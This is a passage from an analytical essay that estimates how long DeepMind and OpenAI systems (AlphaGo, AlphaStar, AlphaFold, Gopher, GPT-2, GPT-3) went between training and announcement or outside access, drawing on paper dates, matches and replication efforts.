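The weights that won the first game existed by 5 October 2015, so at least 114 days passed between training and the announcement. DeepMind may have finished training weeks earlier, before AlphaGo's tournament against other programs, or it may have trained AlphaGo further between the tournament and the match. The training data doesn't help establish the earliest date training could have finished, because human Go games from many years earlier would have served equally well.

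From the last game to the announcement, DeepMind kept the result secret for 110 days. Nature's dates divide up that time:

| Period | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Last game to submission | 9 October to 11 November 2015 | 33 |
| Submission to acceptance | 11 November 2015 to 5 January 2016 | 55 |
| Acceptance to publication | 5 to 27 January 2016 | 22 |

Training must have ended by the date Nature received the manuscript, and the match shows that it ended at least 37 days before then. Throughout this period, the public believed that computers could not yet beat professional players. Hassabis wrote in the announcement that computers "still only play Go as well as amateurs", which was true of every program the public knew about.

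### One name, several programs

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind had kept improving the program since October, so Lee played a stronger version than Fan had. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) distinguishes four versions and gives each an Elo rating, a measure of relative strength in competitive games.

| Version | Results | Chips used to play | Approximate Elo rating |
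|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won its online games and beat Ke Jie 3–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 4 TPUs | over 5,000 |

(GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit neural networks. TPUs are Google's own chips for the purpose.)

On the Elo scale, a player who is D points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. AlphaGo Lee's 600-point lead over AlphaGo Fan means the March program should win about 97 of 100 games against the October one. The gap may look smaller against people, because a program's rating depends partly on games against other programs. Some of the gap may also come from hardware, because AlphaGo searches while it plays and the same weights play better on faster machines. A Go program's strength is therefore less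 fixed at the end of training than a language model's.

Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His main public evidence was five-month-old games by a program that DeepMind had since improved. The forecasters who underestimated Gopher's score in 2021 also relied on outdated evidence, though Lee, unlike them, knew that his opponent existed and that DeepMind was working on it.

AlphaGo Lee's first public result was its first game in Seoul, on 9 March 2016. AlphaGo's announcement is often dated to 27 January 2016, 42 days earlier, but DeepMind may still have been training AlphaGo Lee in February. Training had ended by the first game, and probably ended after 9 October 2015, since DeepMind would presumably have used the stronger version against Fan if it had been ready. If so, AlphaGo Lee's training-to-announcement interval was between 0 and 152 days, compared with at least 114 days for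 AlphaGo Fan.

The Seoul result is weaker evidence of AlphaGo's superiority over Lee than its fame suggests, because an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time. The match showed that AlphaGo could compete at the top level, and later games left no doubt that it was stronger.

### Sixty anonymous games

On 29 December 2016, an unknown player called Magister started beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. The account soon changed its name to Master and later moved to another server, FoxGo. It played about ten games a day and won 60 without a loss. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* notes that some reports counted one game as a tie because the opponent's connection had failed.

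On 4 January 2017, Hassabis revealed that the player Master/Magister was AlphaGo. In the statement, reprinted in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), he called it a "new prototype version" and said DeepMind had arranged the games to check that it was working as well as hoped.

Sixty wins are much stronger evidence than five. A player who won 95 percent of such games would win 60 in a row less than 5 percent of the time. But most of these games gave players only 20 or 30 seconds a move once their short main time ran out. Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, told Scientific American that fast games favour computers, though he expected strong results in slow games too. He was proved right in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 at a slow pace during a five-day event in Wuzhen, China.

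Outsiders could see Master's strength from 29 December, but DeepMind did not announce that the program was its own until 4 January. Many of the players suspected that Master was a computer because it hardly rested and won every game. They could not tell whose it was, since Chinese and South Korean teams were also trying to build a strong Go program. Anonymity made the test more informative because DeepMind's name did not affect how people played, although the Wall Street Journal reported that Ke Jie knew in advance.

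"Outside contact" describes these players' games better than "outside access". The players typed in moves and received replies, much as a user of OpenAI's API typed in text, but they could not ask for a game with AlphaGo, choose a starting position or get its evaluation of a move. A member of DeepMind's staff entered AlphaGo's moves by hand. If the games did count as access, the interval from announcement to first access would be −6 days, but that figure would not show when Go players could use the program themselves.

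The version that played online had finished training by 29 December 2016, unless DeepMind changed it between games. It probably finished after the match in Seoul, which ended on 15 March 2016. On these assumptions, DeepMind announced it between 6 and 295 days after training ended.

DeepMind also used the name Master for the version that beat Ke Jie. If the weights were the same, they were at least 145 days old when that match began on 23 May. If DeepMind had retrained the program after 4 January, the new ones were at most 139 days old. The word "prototype" suggests that DeepMind intended to do more work on the program, but some of that work could have been on the search or the hardware rather than the weights.

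### AlphaGo Zero and the match in Wuzhen

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play and improving by playing against itself. It used one network, where earlier versions had used two. Silver and Hassabis report that it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and was stronger than Master after 40 days. DeepMind announced it on 18 October 2017, with a second paper in Nature.

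AlphaGo Zero played no public match against a person, so the journal's record is the best evidence of when its training ended. Nature received the manuscript on 7 April 2017, 194 days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Three days after submitting it, DeepMind (2017) announced the event in Wuzhen. Ke Jie began playing there 46 days after Nature received the paper on AlphaGo's successor.

DeepMind may well have already surpassed the program that beat Ke Jie by the time he lost, but the received date cannot prove it, because DeepMind could have added results until Nature accepted the paper on 13 September. If the April manuscript covered only the three-day version, DeepMind could have trained the 40-day version over the summer. In that case, the stronger version is certain only to have existed by the time Nature accepted the paper, 35 days before the announcement. The 194-day minimum is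 safer for the three-day version, although it still assumes that DeepMind did not repeat the run during the review. DeepMind could settle the question by publishing the first manuscript.

The public knew little of this in May. On the last day of the event, Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that they planned to publish "one final academic paper later this year" about improvements to the program's efficiency and generality. The paper had already been at Nature for 50 days. They also said that AlphaGo had become its own teacher since the match with Lee, but did not mention a version that had started from random play.

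### AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar

DeepMind handled its next two board-game systems differently, publishing each as a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) more than a year before the journal version. AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its preprint appeared on 5 December 2017, and the version in Science followed on 7 December 2018, 367 days later. MuZero, which learns to play without being given the rules, appeared as a preprint on 19 November 2019 and in Nature on 23 December 2020, 400 days later.

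AlphaZero and MuZero were both announced in preprints, so using the journal date adds more than a year to the wait. This mistake is easy to make with MuZero because DeepMind's own list of research posts puts it under December 2020. For Go, the AlphaZero preprint reports 34 hours of training and the Science paper reports 13 days. The two papers therefore describe different weights, and the time between their publication dates is not how long any one system waited.

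The end of training is hard to date for either system. It came before the preprint, but no match against a person gives a tighter latest date, and no data cutoff gives an earliest one. The AlphaZero described in the December 2017 preprint trained in hours rather than months, so DeepMind could have trained it shortly before writing the paper, but could also have had it for some time. These cases don't help estimate how long DeepMind typically waited.

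AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, first Dario Wünsch and then, on 19 December, Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), whom it beat 5–0. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind kept the victories secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. The agents that beat Komincz had therefore finished training at least 36 days before the announcement. The gap was probably not much longer, because DeepMind had trained its agents for another week between the two matches.

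The broadcast also included a live game in which Komincz beat a different version, one that had to view the map more as a person does. The public saw this version lose on the same day it learned that others had won. Reporting only that "AlphaStar" won in December and lost in January would wrongly suggest that the program had got worse.

In July 2019 DeepMind returned to anonymous play, but this time players had notice. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced in a post titled *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that experimental versions of AlphaStar would soon appear in ranked games in Europe. Players could opt in, but would not know which opponent was AlphaStar. The notice and the choice to opt in made this fairer to players than the Master games had been to Go professionals, and the anonymity still stopped people from changing their style to suit a machine.

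DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the final version on 30 October, reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of StarCraft II's three races. This ranking is more informative than a short match because it draws on many opponents. AlphaStar was also now playing under limits that a professional player had approved, including at most 22 actions every five seconds.

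DeepMind trained the final version without building on agents from earlier experiments. It called the January program "preliminary" and said it had taken on the harder task since then, so training of the final version presumably ended after 24 January. If so, the interval between the end of training and 30 October was at most 279 days. It must also have been more than zero, since the anonymous games and the Nature paper both came after training.

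| Version | Latest end of training, and the evidence | Announced | Training to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5 October 2015, first game | 27 January 2016 | at least 114 days |
| AlphaGo Lee | 9 March 2016, first game | 9 March 2016 | 0 to 152 days |
| AlphaGo Master, online | 29 December 2016, first game | 4 January 2017 | 6 to 295 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 7 April 2017, paper received | 18 October 2017 | at least 194 days |
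| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 13 September 2017, paper accepted | 18 October 2017 | at least 35 days |
| AlphaZero | 5 December 2017, preprint | 5 December 2017 | no firm upper limit |
| AlphaStar, against Komincz | 19 December 2018, match | 24 January 2019 | at least 36 days |
| AlphaStar, final version | 30 October 2019, paper | 30 October 2019 | 0 to 279 days |
| MuZero | 19 November 2019, preprint | 19 November 2019 | no firm upper limit |

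The upper limits for AlphaGo Lee, Master and the final AlphaStar depend on the likely but unproven assumption that DeepMind had not yet trained them when it used a weaker version in public or against a champion.

### How much of the delay was peer review

Nature published the first AlphaGo paper 77 days after DeepMind submitted it, and the AlphaGo Zero paper after 194 days. DeepMind couldn't make the reviewers hurry, but it chose to stay silent during review. Nature allows researchers to post a preprint before or during review, as DeepMind did with MuZero. If DeepMind had posted the first AlphaGo paper on the day it submitted it, the public would have heard of the victory over Fan 33 days after the last game instead of 110.

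DeepMind had reasons to wait before announcing that its program had beaten a professional at Go. The claim was surprising enough to benefit from independent review, and publishing in Nature on the day of the announcement brought it far more attention than a preprint would have. The press could also read a reviewed paper and the game records straight away. Until the announcement, only DeepMind, Fan and the few people involved in the match and the review knew the result.

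Some of the delay came from DeepMind rather than from journals. DeepMind chose to wait 36 days between AlphaStar's win over Komincz and the broadcast. It also chose the six-day delay during the Master games, which the anonymous test required. For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind needed the 33 days before submission to write the paper, which was quick for work of that size.

None of these waits seems to have come from fear of misuse. A Go program can't write spam or fake a photograph, and DeepMind gave no safety reason for keeping the results quiet. The waits therefore show how long papers and publicity alone could delay an announcement. AlphaGo Zero's delay was at least half a year if the first manuscript described the three-day version, so a similar delay for a language model is not by itself evidence that the developer was being careful.

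### Release without a program to use

Under the definitions used for the other systems, DeepMind never released any version of AlphaGo. It did not offer the program through an API or publish its weights, and it kept replacing one version with a stronger one. The magazine Tabletop Gaming (2017) reported on 31 May 2017 that AlphaGo itself would not be released to the public. In a post four days earlier, DeepMind had said only that the program would play no more competitive matches.

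Go players instead got records of AlphaGo's games. Starting on 27 May, Hassabis and Silver published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, releasing ten a day. Shi Yue, a former world champion, compared them to games "from far in the future". DeepMind later published games by AlphaGo Zero and replays of AlphaStar's ranked matches. Like OpenAI's samples of GPT-2's writing, the 50 games did not let people try inputs of their own. This is a serious gap for a Go player, who would naturally want to know what would have happened after a different reply to a surprising move.

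DeepMind partly filled that gap in December 2017 with an online teaching tool, which it had promised in May. The tool used the Master version of AlphaGo to estimate the chances of winning in about 6,000 openings, drawn from some 230,000 human games. If Master had the same weights as in the online games, they were at least eleven months old. Anyone could look up the positions the tool covered, but users could not enter new ones or play against AlphaGo.

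At the Wuzhen event in May 2017, two leading professionals each played a game with AlphaGo as a partner. This was real use of the system, but it was limited to one game each, at DeepMind's invitation. Ordinary players still had no way to try AlphaGo, so giving this as the date of first outside access would be misleading.

DeepMind's papers did more to give people access to a strong Go program. Hassabis and Silver hoped other developers would use the methods to build their own programs. Some did, and a few of the results were open versions that anyone could download.

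## AlphaFold: blind assessments, paper, code and database

Outsiders could eventually download and run AlphaFold, unlike AlphaGo and Gopher. Independent scientists measured how well AlphaFold 2 worked in a blind assessment before DeepMind announced it on 30 November 2020. DeepMind published its code and weights 227 days after the announcement.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), reported 180 million known sequences and only about 170,000 known shapes. The protein structure problem is to calculate the shape from the sequence. A computer can't try every shape, because by one estimate a typical protein could fold into 10^300 of them.

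### How CASP works

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting proteins' shapes from their sequences every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or are about to find, and release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, according to the organisers' report on the 2020 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors, who see each group's number but not its name, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

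The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of these percentages, so a prediction with 80, 90, 98 and 100 percent scores 92. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, describe a prediction scoring about 20 as largely random and one scoring about 50 as having the right overall shape. They consider a model that scores above 95 as accurate as a laboratory structure, while CASP's organisers use a threshold of about 90.

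CASP's deadline dates an ability more reliably than a developer's own test, because the developer decides when to run the test and which results to publish. CASP began partly because of doubts about whether predictors already had the answers. Lupas and colleagues recall that some successes claimed in the early 1990s may have involved proteins whose shapes the predictors already knew. Entrants also can't choose easy cases. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the system, notes that a newly solved structure picked at random is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets.

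However, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the CASP category that allows human help, and a researcher checked the predictions before submission. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's interventions raised the average score by 1.14 points over what the automatic system could do when each protein was released. With the system as it stood at the end of the round, the same interventions would have added 0.01 points. The score therefore mostly reflects the program, whereas in the first news studies of GPT-2, people picked the best stories by hand.

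### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. The original AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then a separate procedure to bend the chain until it fitted those distances. AlphaFold came first, but Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational" because it produced the best model in only about a third of cases.

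The groups made their predictions in mid-2018, and CASP presented the results in December. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) lists a copy of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known shapes, from 15 March 2018, so training ended after that date and at most about eight and a half months before the announcement. Some of the weights were probably newer, because the team started using a newly trained network partway through the round.

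DeepMind took much longer to publish the full method. The paper appeared in Nature on 15 January 2020, more than thirteen months after the results and 288 days after the journal received it.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind released no code for AlphaFold 1 after the 2018 round, while DeepMind says it published code with the paper. That code included the network that predicts distances but not the software that prepares the data for a new protein, so biologists could not run AlphaFold 1 on a protein of their choice before AlphaFold 2 superseded it. By the definitions used for the other systems, DeepMind never released AlphaFold 1.

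### AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which was a new design. The program first looks up related proteins, often from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. The network uses this evidence and its current estimate of how the amino acids relate in space to update each other, then produces coordinates for the atoms. It feeds the result back through itself several times to refine it, and also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

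AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest group of proteins. About two thirds of its predictions scored above 90, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The assessors noticed these results months before the public heard of them. Lupas and colleagues describe an online meeting in August 2020 at which one assessor said that group 427, whose name they did not yet know, was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data from a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so no entrant could have looked it up, but a sufficiently accurate prediction would supply the information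 missing from the data. The laboratory added the protein to the round and solved the structure using group 427's predictions. Other groups predicted the overall shape correctly, but their models differed from the real structure in too many places to be much use.

This was an unusually strong test because a leaked answer could not explain the result, whereas it could explain a high score on a protein that some laboratory had already solved.

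### When training ended, and how long biologists waited

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures published no later than 30 April 2018, two years before the assessment round. This cutoff gives only a loose early bound on when training ended. They also used the first 2020 edition of a protein sequence database during training, so training continued into 2020.

The DeepMind team retrained the model during the contest, which narrows the dates further. The team had found that the model handled very long proteins badly and could leave parts of them unfolded. To correct this, it trained the model further on stretches of 384 amino acids instead of 256, then used the improved version for later targets. According to the method paper, this extra stage takes about four days, which is short enough to fit within the contest.

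DeepMind gives May to July 2020 as the dates of the round. If the improved version finished training in those months, it was announced 122 to 213 days later. The end of the round is slightly uncertain, because Lupas's laboratory says it added its protein after a meeting in August. If training ended as late as 31 August, the interval would be 91 days.

| Step | Date | Days after announcement | Days after end of training |
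|---|---|---|---|
| Results announced | 30 November 2020 | 0 | 122 to 213 |
| Paper, code and weights | 15 July 2021 | 227 | 349 to 440 |
| Database opened | 22 July 2021 | 234 | 356 to 447 |
| Database extended to about 200 million structures | July 2022 | 578 to 608 | 700 to 821 |

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method and usable code on the same day, so biologists waited equally long to understand it and to run it. First outside access, open access and the release of the weights also coincided, although the licence at first allowed only non-commercial use of the weights. On 20 July, Synced (2021) described the model as open-sourced. The last column applies to the version from the contest. DeepMind later trained the models further to add another measure of confidence, and released that version sooner after training.

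Nature received the paper on 11 May 2021, 162 days after the announcement, and published it 65 days later, making the total wait 227 days. During this period, DeepMind also made the program faster by dropping a step that averaged over repeated runs, with almost no loss of accuracy. For a protein of 256 amino acids, this cut the network's running time on one graphics card from 4.8 minutes to 0.6 minutes. The faster program was more useful to a university laboratory, but the change does not show that DeepMind needed seven months to prepare the release.

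### Coronavirus structures without the program

DeepMind published some of AlphaFold's predictions well before it published the program. On 5 March 2020 it put predicted shapes of several coronavirus proteins online for researchers to use. DeepMind now lists its post about these predictions under August 2020, the month of its last revision.

The CASP organisers also ran a special exercise on ten coronavirus proteins that had no known structure. DeepMind took part with an earlier version of AlphaFold 2. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, DeepMind's predictions for them were by far the most accurate. But biologists could not tell this in advance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the methods for judging predictions gave widely different results, and that only one ranked an AlphaFold model first, for a single protein.

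Biologists therefore had excellent predictions but little reason to prefer them to the others. If they had known how AlphaFold 2 would score in the main round, they could have given its predictions more weight. Publishing outputs helps less when outsiders don't know how good the system is, and biologists could not run AlphaFold on proteins with known shapes to find out.

DeepMind released many more predictions in July 2021, when it opened a database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The database covered nearly all human proteins from the start, and biologists could look up a protein without installing anything. By then the method paper had been published and the program estimated the reliability of its predictions, so users could better judge which ones to trust.

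The database was also more useful than OpenAI's collection of GPT-2 samples or DeepMind's 50 AlphaGo games. Many biologists want the shape of a natural protein, and for them a stored prediction can be as useful as the program itself. Someone who designs a new protein still needs the program, because no database can contain every sequence a person might invent.

### The dispute over the undisclosed method

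After the results came out in November 2020, many biologists complained that DeepMind had claimed a solution without explaining it well enough for others to check or use. The organisers partly agreed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that CASP expects conference speakers to describe their methods in about as much detail as a published paper, and that DeepMind did not. In an article published almost six months after the conference, Lupas and colleagues could still outline the method only "to the extent revealed".

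The complaint was especially strong in this field because DeepMind had relied on shared work, so other groups had good reason to expect the same openness in return. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories around the world had deposited in a public archive, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that its 2018 system built directly on ideas from the CASP community.

DeepMind said in its announcement that it was preparing a paper for a peer-reviewed journal "in due course" and exploring how to give broader access to AlphaFold. In the meantime it was working with a small number of specialist groups on proteins involved in disease, and it invited other researchers to send proposals. It gave no date for the paper and did not promise to release the code. A biologist deciding whether to spend a year determining a protein's structure in the laboratory could not tell whether AlphaFold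 would be available in time.

The CASP organisers accepted that a company works under different constraints from a university and that CASP cannot insist on the release of code and data. They also doubted that the delay mattered much. After 2018, other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 within two years, despite the late paper and the lack of usable code. By the time the organisers wrote their report, David Baker's group had reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's.

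This argument works better for people who build prediction programs than for people who use them. Developers could work from the outline that DeepMind gave at the conference, but a laboratory stuck on a single protein could not, so the 227-day wait was a real loss for these users. The structure that Lupas's group had failed to solve for almost a decade shows what such a laboratory stood to gain.

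The complaint about the conference was justified, but the overall delay looks less unusual. The full method for AlphaFold 1 took almost twice as long to appear and caused less trouble, probably because far fewer people needed that program. Commercial caution may also have contributed to the delay. Eleven of the team filed provisional patent applications on predicting protein structures, and applicants can have reason to keep a method secret until they file. Their published declaration gives no filing dates, so it is unclear whether the applications caused any delay.

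### AlphaFold 3: a website first, code later

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. The new version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. The same day, the companies opened a free website where researchers could run it for non-commercial purposes. The site limited daily predictions and offered only a short list of small molecules, so users could not test new drug compounds of their own.

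The paper included pseudocode, a written outline of the program's steps, but no code, so a reader would have had to write and train the program again to check the results. More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter of protest to Nature, whose policy normally requires authors to make their code available. They argued that a claim nobody can reproduce does not meet the standard for a scientific paper. Nature's editors defended the exception partly by arguing that journals should work with private companies, which often do not publish their research.

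DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper. It gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them.

| | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | December 2018 | 30 November 2020 | 8 May 2024 |
| Method paper | over 13 months later | 227 days later | same day |
| Outside use on a chosen protein | never | 227 days later | same day, on a limited website |
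| Code for the whole program | never | 227 days later | 187 days later |
| Weights without an application | only for part of the system | 227 days later | not offered |

The last column shows the published version's results. DeepMind had shown results from an unfinished version on 31 October 2023, 190 days before the paper and the website came out. If that preview counts as the announcement, outsiders waited almost as long to use AlphaFold 3 as they had to use AlphaFold 2.

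AlphaFold 3 was the most open of the three if judged only by outside access on the day of the paper. That access suited biologists who wanted a quick prediction, but scientists who wanted to check the method, improve it or use it to develop drugs were better off with AlphaFold 2. The protests of 2020 were about DeepMind not yet having published its method, while those of 2024 were about a published paper that others could not fully test.

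### How far the comparison with general-purpose models goes

AlphaFold is a poor guide to how long a developer needs to make a general-purpose model safe. DeepMind gave no safety reason for withholding the program when it announced AlphaFold 2, and the known delays came from writing, review and engineering. Language model developers also have to do some of this work, but they can sell access without publishing a paper, as OpenAI did with versions of InstructGPT.

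AlphaFold 2 could run on a single graphics card, so many university laboratories could use the released weights right away, but few could have run a language model as large as Gopher. A database can replace AlphaFold for many purposes because the list of catalogued proteins is finite, but no stored set of answers could do the same for a language model.

The abilities of a general-purpose model would also be harder to date than AlphaFold's. AlphaFold has one main ability, and CASP had spent more than twenty years developing a way to measure it. A blind contest could show that a language model could solve certain mathematical problems by a certain day, but it would provide little evidence of the model's ability to write malicious code or deceive people unless the organisers had also tested for those abilities.

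The change in access between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 is more relevant to general-purpose models. DeepMind let anyone download the earlier program, then restricted the later one when its sister company Isomorphic Labs had a direct commercial use for it. OpenAI had made a similar change between GPT-2 and GPT-3. DeepMind had also consulted experts about biological risks before releasing AlphaFold 3, so commercial interest may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. But Isomorphic's interests explain the website's ban on commercial use better than those risks do.

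## Outside estimates of delay, and how soon others matched these systems

Cottier (2022) estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both estimates appear in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities of how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. They are smaller than the full time from training to announcement because Cottier counted only the delay that the developer could have avoided.

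### How Cottier built his database

Most of the research took place between April and August 2022. Cottier started from an existing database of machine-learning systems and kept the language models whose training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He removed models that use only part of their network for each input. Then he added models that people told him about and went through a list of recent Chinese models. He also asked Connor Leahy, who co-founded the volunteer research group EleutherAI, what attempts to replicate GPT-3 he knew of. Finally, he interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

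He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", and the other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, seemed to be failed attempts at such a model. For each of the nine, he recorded or estimated when the developer produced it, how much the computing cost, how many people built it, and what the developer published.

Cottier warns on the database's cover sheet that it is incomplete and that his sources are not always the most reliable ones available. For many of his numbers, he gives a range that he thought was 90 percent likely to contain the true value. He set some of these ranges by asking himself what he would be willing to bet.

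### Four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher

The avoidable delay is the time between training and announcement, minus the shortest time in which the team could have tested the model and written the paper.

For GPT-3, Cottier guessed that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper. He estimated P at about three months, based on his sense of how long each step takes. He would allow less for most AI papers, but the GPT-3 paper was long and seemed to have taken unusual effort. For Gopher, he used the model card's date of December 2020, twelve months before the paper, and again subtracted three months for P.

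| | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, as estimated in the study | October 2019 | December 2020 |
| Training to announcement | 7 months | 12 months |
| Time needed for tests and writing | 3 months | 3 months |
| Avoidable delay | 4 months | 9 months |
| Avoidable delay, using the primary dates and the same 3 months | 0 to 302 days | 251 to 273 days |

The Gopher estimate agrees well with DeepMind's own record of the training run, though nine months is at the top of the range. P, the time allowed for each paper, remains uncertain. Three months may be too few for Gopher's paper, which is unusually long. For comparison, Meta took four months to publish its copy of GPT-3 after training it, according to the study, although it wanted researchers to have the model. Allowing four months for each paper would reduce the estimated delays to three months for GPT-3 and eight for Gopher.

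The GPT-3 estimate is much weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows T. The estimated date of October 2019 is impossible if the web data ran to the end of that December. At most 149 days would then have passed before publication, and if three months of that went to work, the delay was no more than two months. Rethink Priorities' 90 percent ranges for the models' dates are between one and eight months wide, with Gopher's among the narrowest. An eight-month range centred on October would allow an avoidable delay of almost nothing to about eight months. Cottier calls the GPT-3 figure a low-confidence best guess.

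The evidence that OpenAI deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper is better than the evidence for how long it did so. Cottier quotes a senior member of OpenAI who told the researcher Toby Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that the company had held the paper back. This person spoke of a delay of months, which fits two months as well as six. They linked the delay to concern about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and described the strain of waiting while another laboratory might publish first.

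Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier speculates that the same reason explains the date of the Gopher paper, but Irving's statement was not about the date.

### Hidden time and exclusive time

Hidden time is another name for the training-to-announcement interval, A − T. Exclusive time is how long its developer was the only one to have such a system. If R is the day on which somebody else first had one about as good, then:

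exclusive time = R − T = (A − T) + (R − A)

A developer can end hidden time at any time by announcing the system, but exclusive time also depends on what others can build. If another developer builds a similar system before the announcement, the public may not know about either one.

How soon others matched a system also depends on whether one counts to the date a rival laboratory privately finished a comparable model or the date the public could download one, which may be much later. The private date matters more for judging a race between laboratories, while the public date matters more for judging how soon outsiders could misuse the ability. Private dates are often unknown, so estimates based on published systems tend to overstate how long the first developer was alone.

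### GPT-2: a copy before the original

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* predicted that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to replicate it. The post estimated that a machine costing around $20,000 could train the model in ten months, and pointed out that many organisations had access to far more computing power.

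By 20 August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not say when they finished or which of the four sizes they matched. OpenAI also listed an NVIDIA model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. NVIDIA had therefore built a larger model than OpenAI's unreleased one within 187 days of GPT-2's announcement, and perhaps well before that.

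Two student projects show how much a "replication" can vary. Connor Leahy, later of EleutherAI, was then an unfunded undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter one. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release a full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after discussions with researchers.

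Leahy's evaluation of his model suggests that he had matched GPT-2's size but not its ability. In *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing his model would not have had the same impact as releasing GPT-2. He still thought someone could use it to build a better model with much less computing. He also felt that publishing it would undermine his argument for caution.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of the text generator GROVER to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Google provided the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

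OpenAI had withheld WebText, so the students built their own version from pages linked on Reddit, leaving out Wikipedia and very short documents. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. This is reasonable evidence of a match, but they did not test whether readers found the two models' writing equally believable. They said they had tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation.

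The students repeated the GROVER team's case for publishing large generators, and added that if two beginners could replicate GPT-2, many other people could too. This second point is stronger for August than for February, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, because GROVER's code, which saved the students much of the work, was not yet public in February.

For the largest GPT-2, hidden time was between 0 and 410 days. The Brown copy appeared 189 days after the announcement, so OpenAI's exclusive time, judged by what the public could download, was between 189 and 599 days. OpenAI released its own weights 75 days after the copy, so for more than a quarter of the 264-day wait, the public could already download a comparable model. The delay may still have put off people who had not heard of the copy or did not trust it, but it could no longer do much to stop a determined programmer.

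Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes renewed interest in the students' dataset after chatbots became popular.

### GPT-3: seven months, or twenty-three

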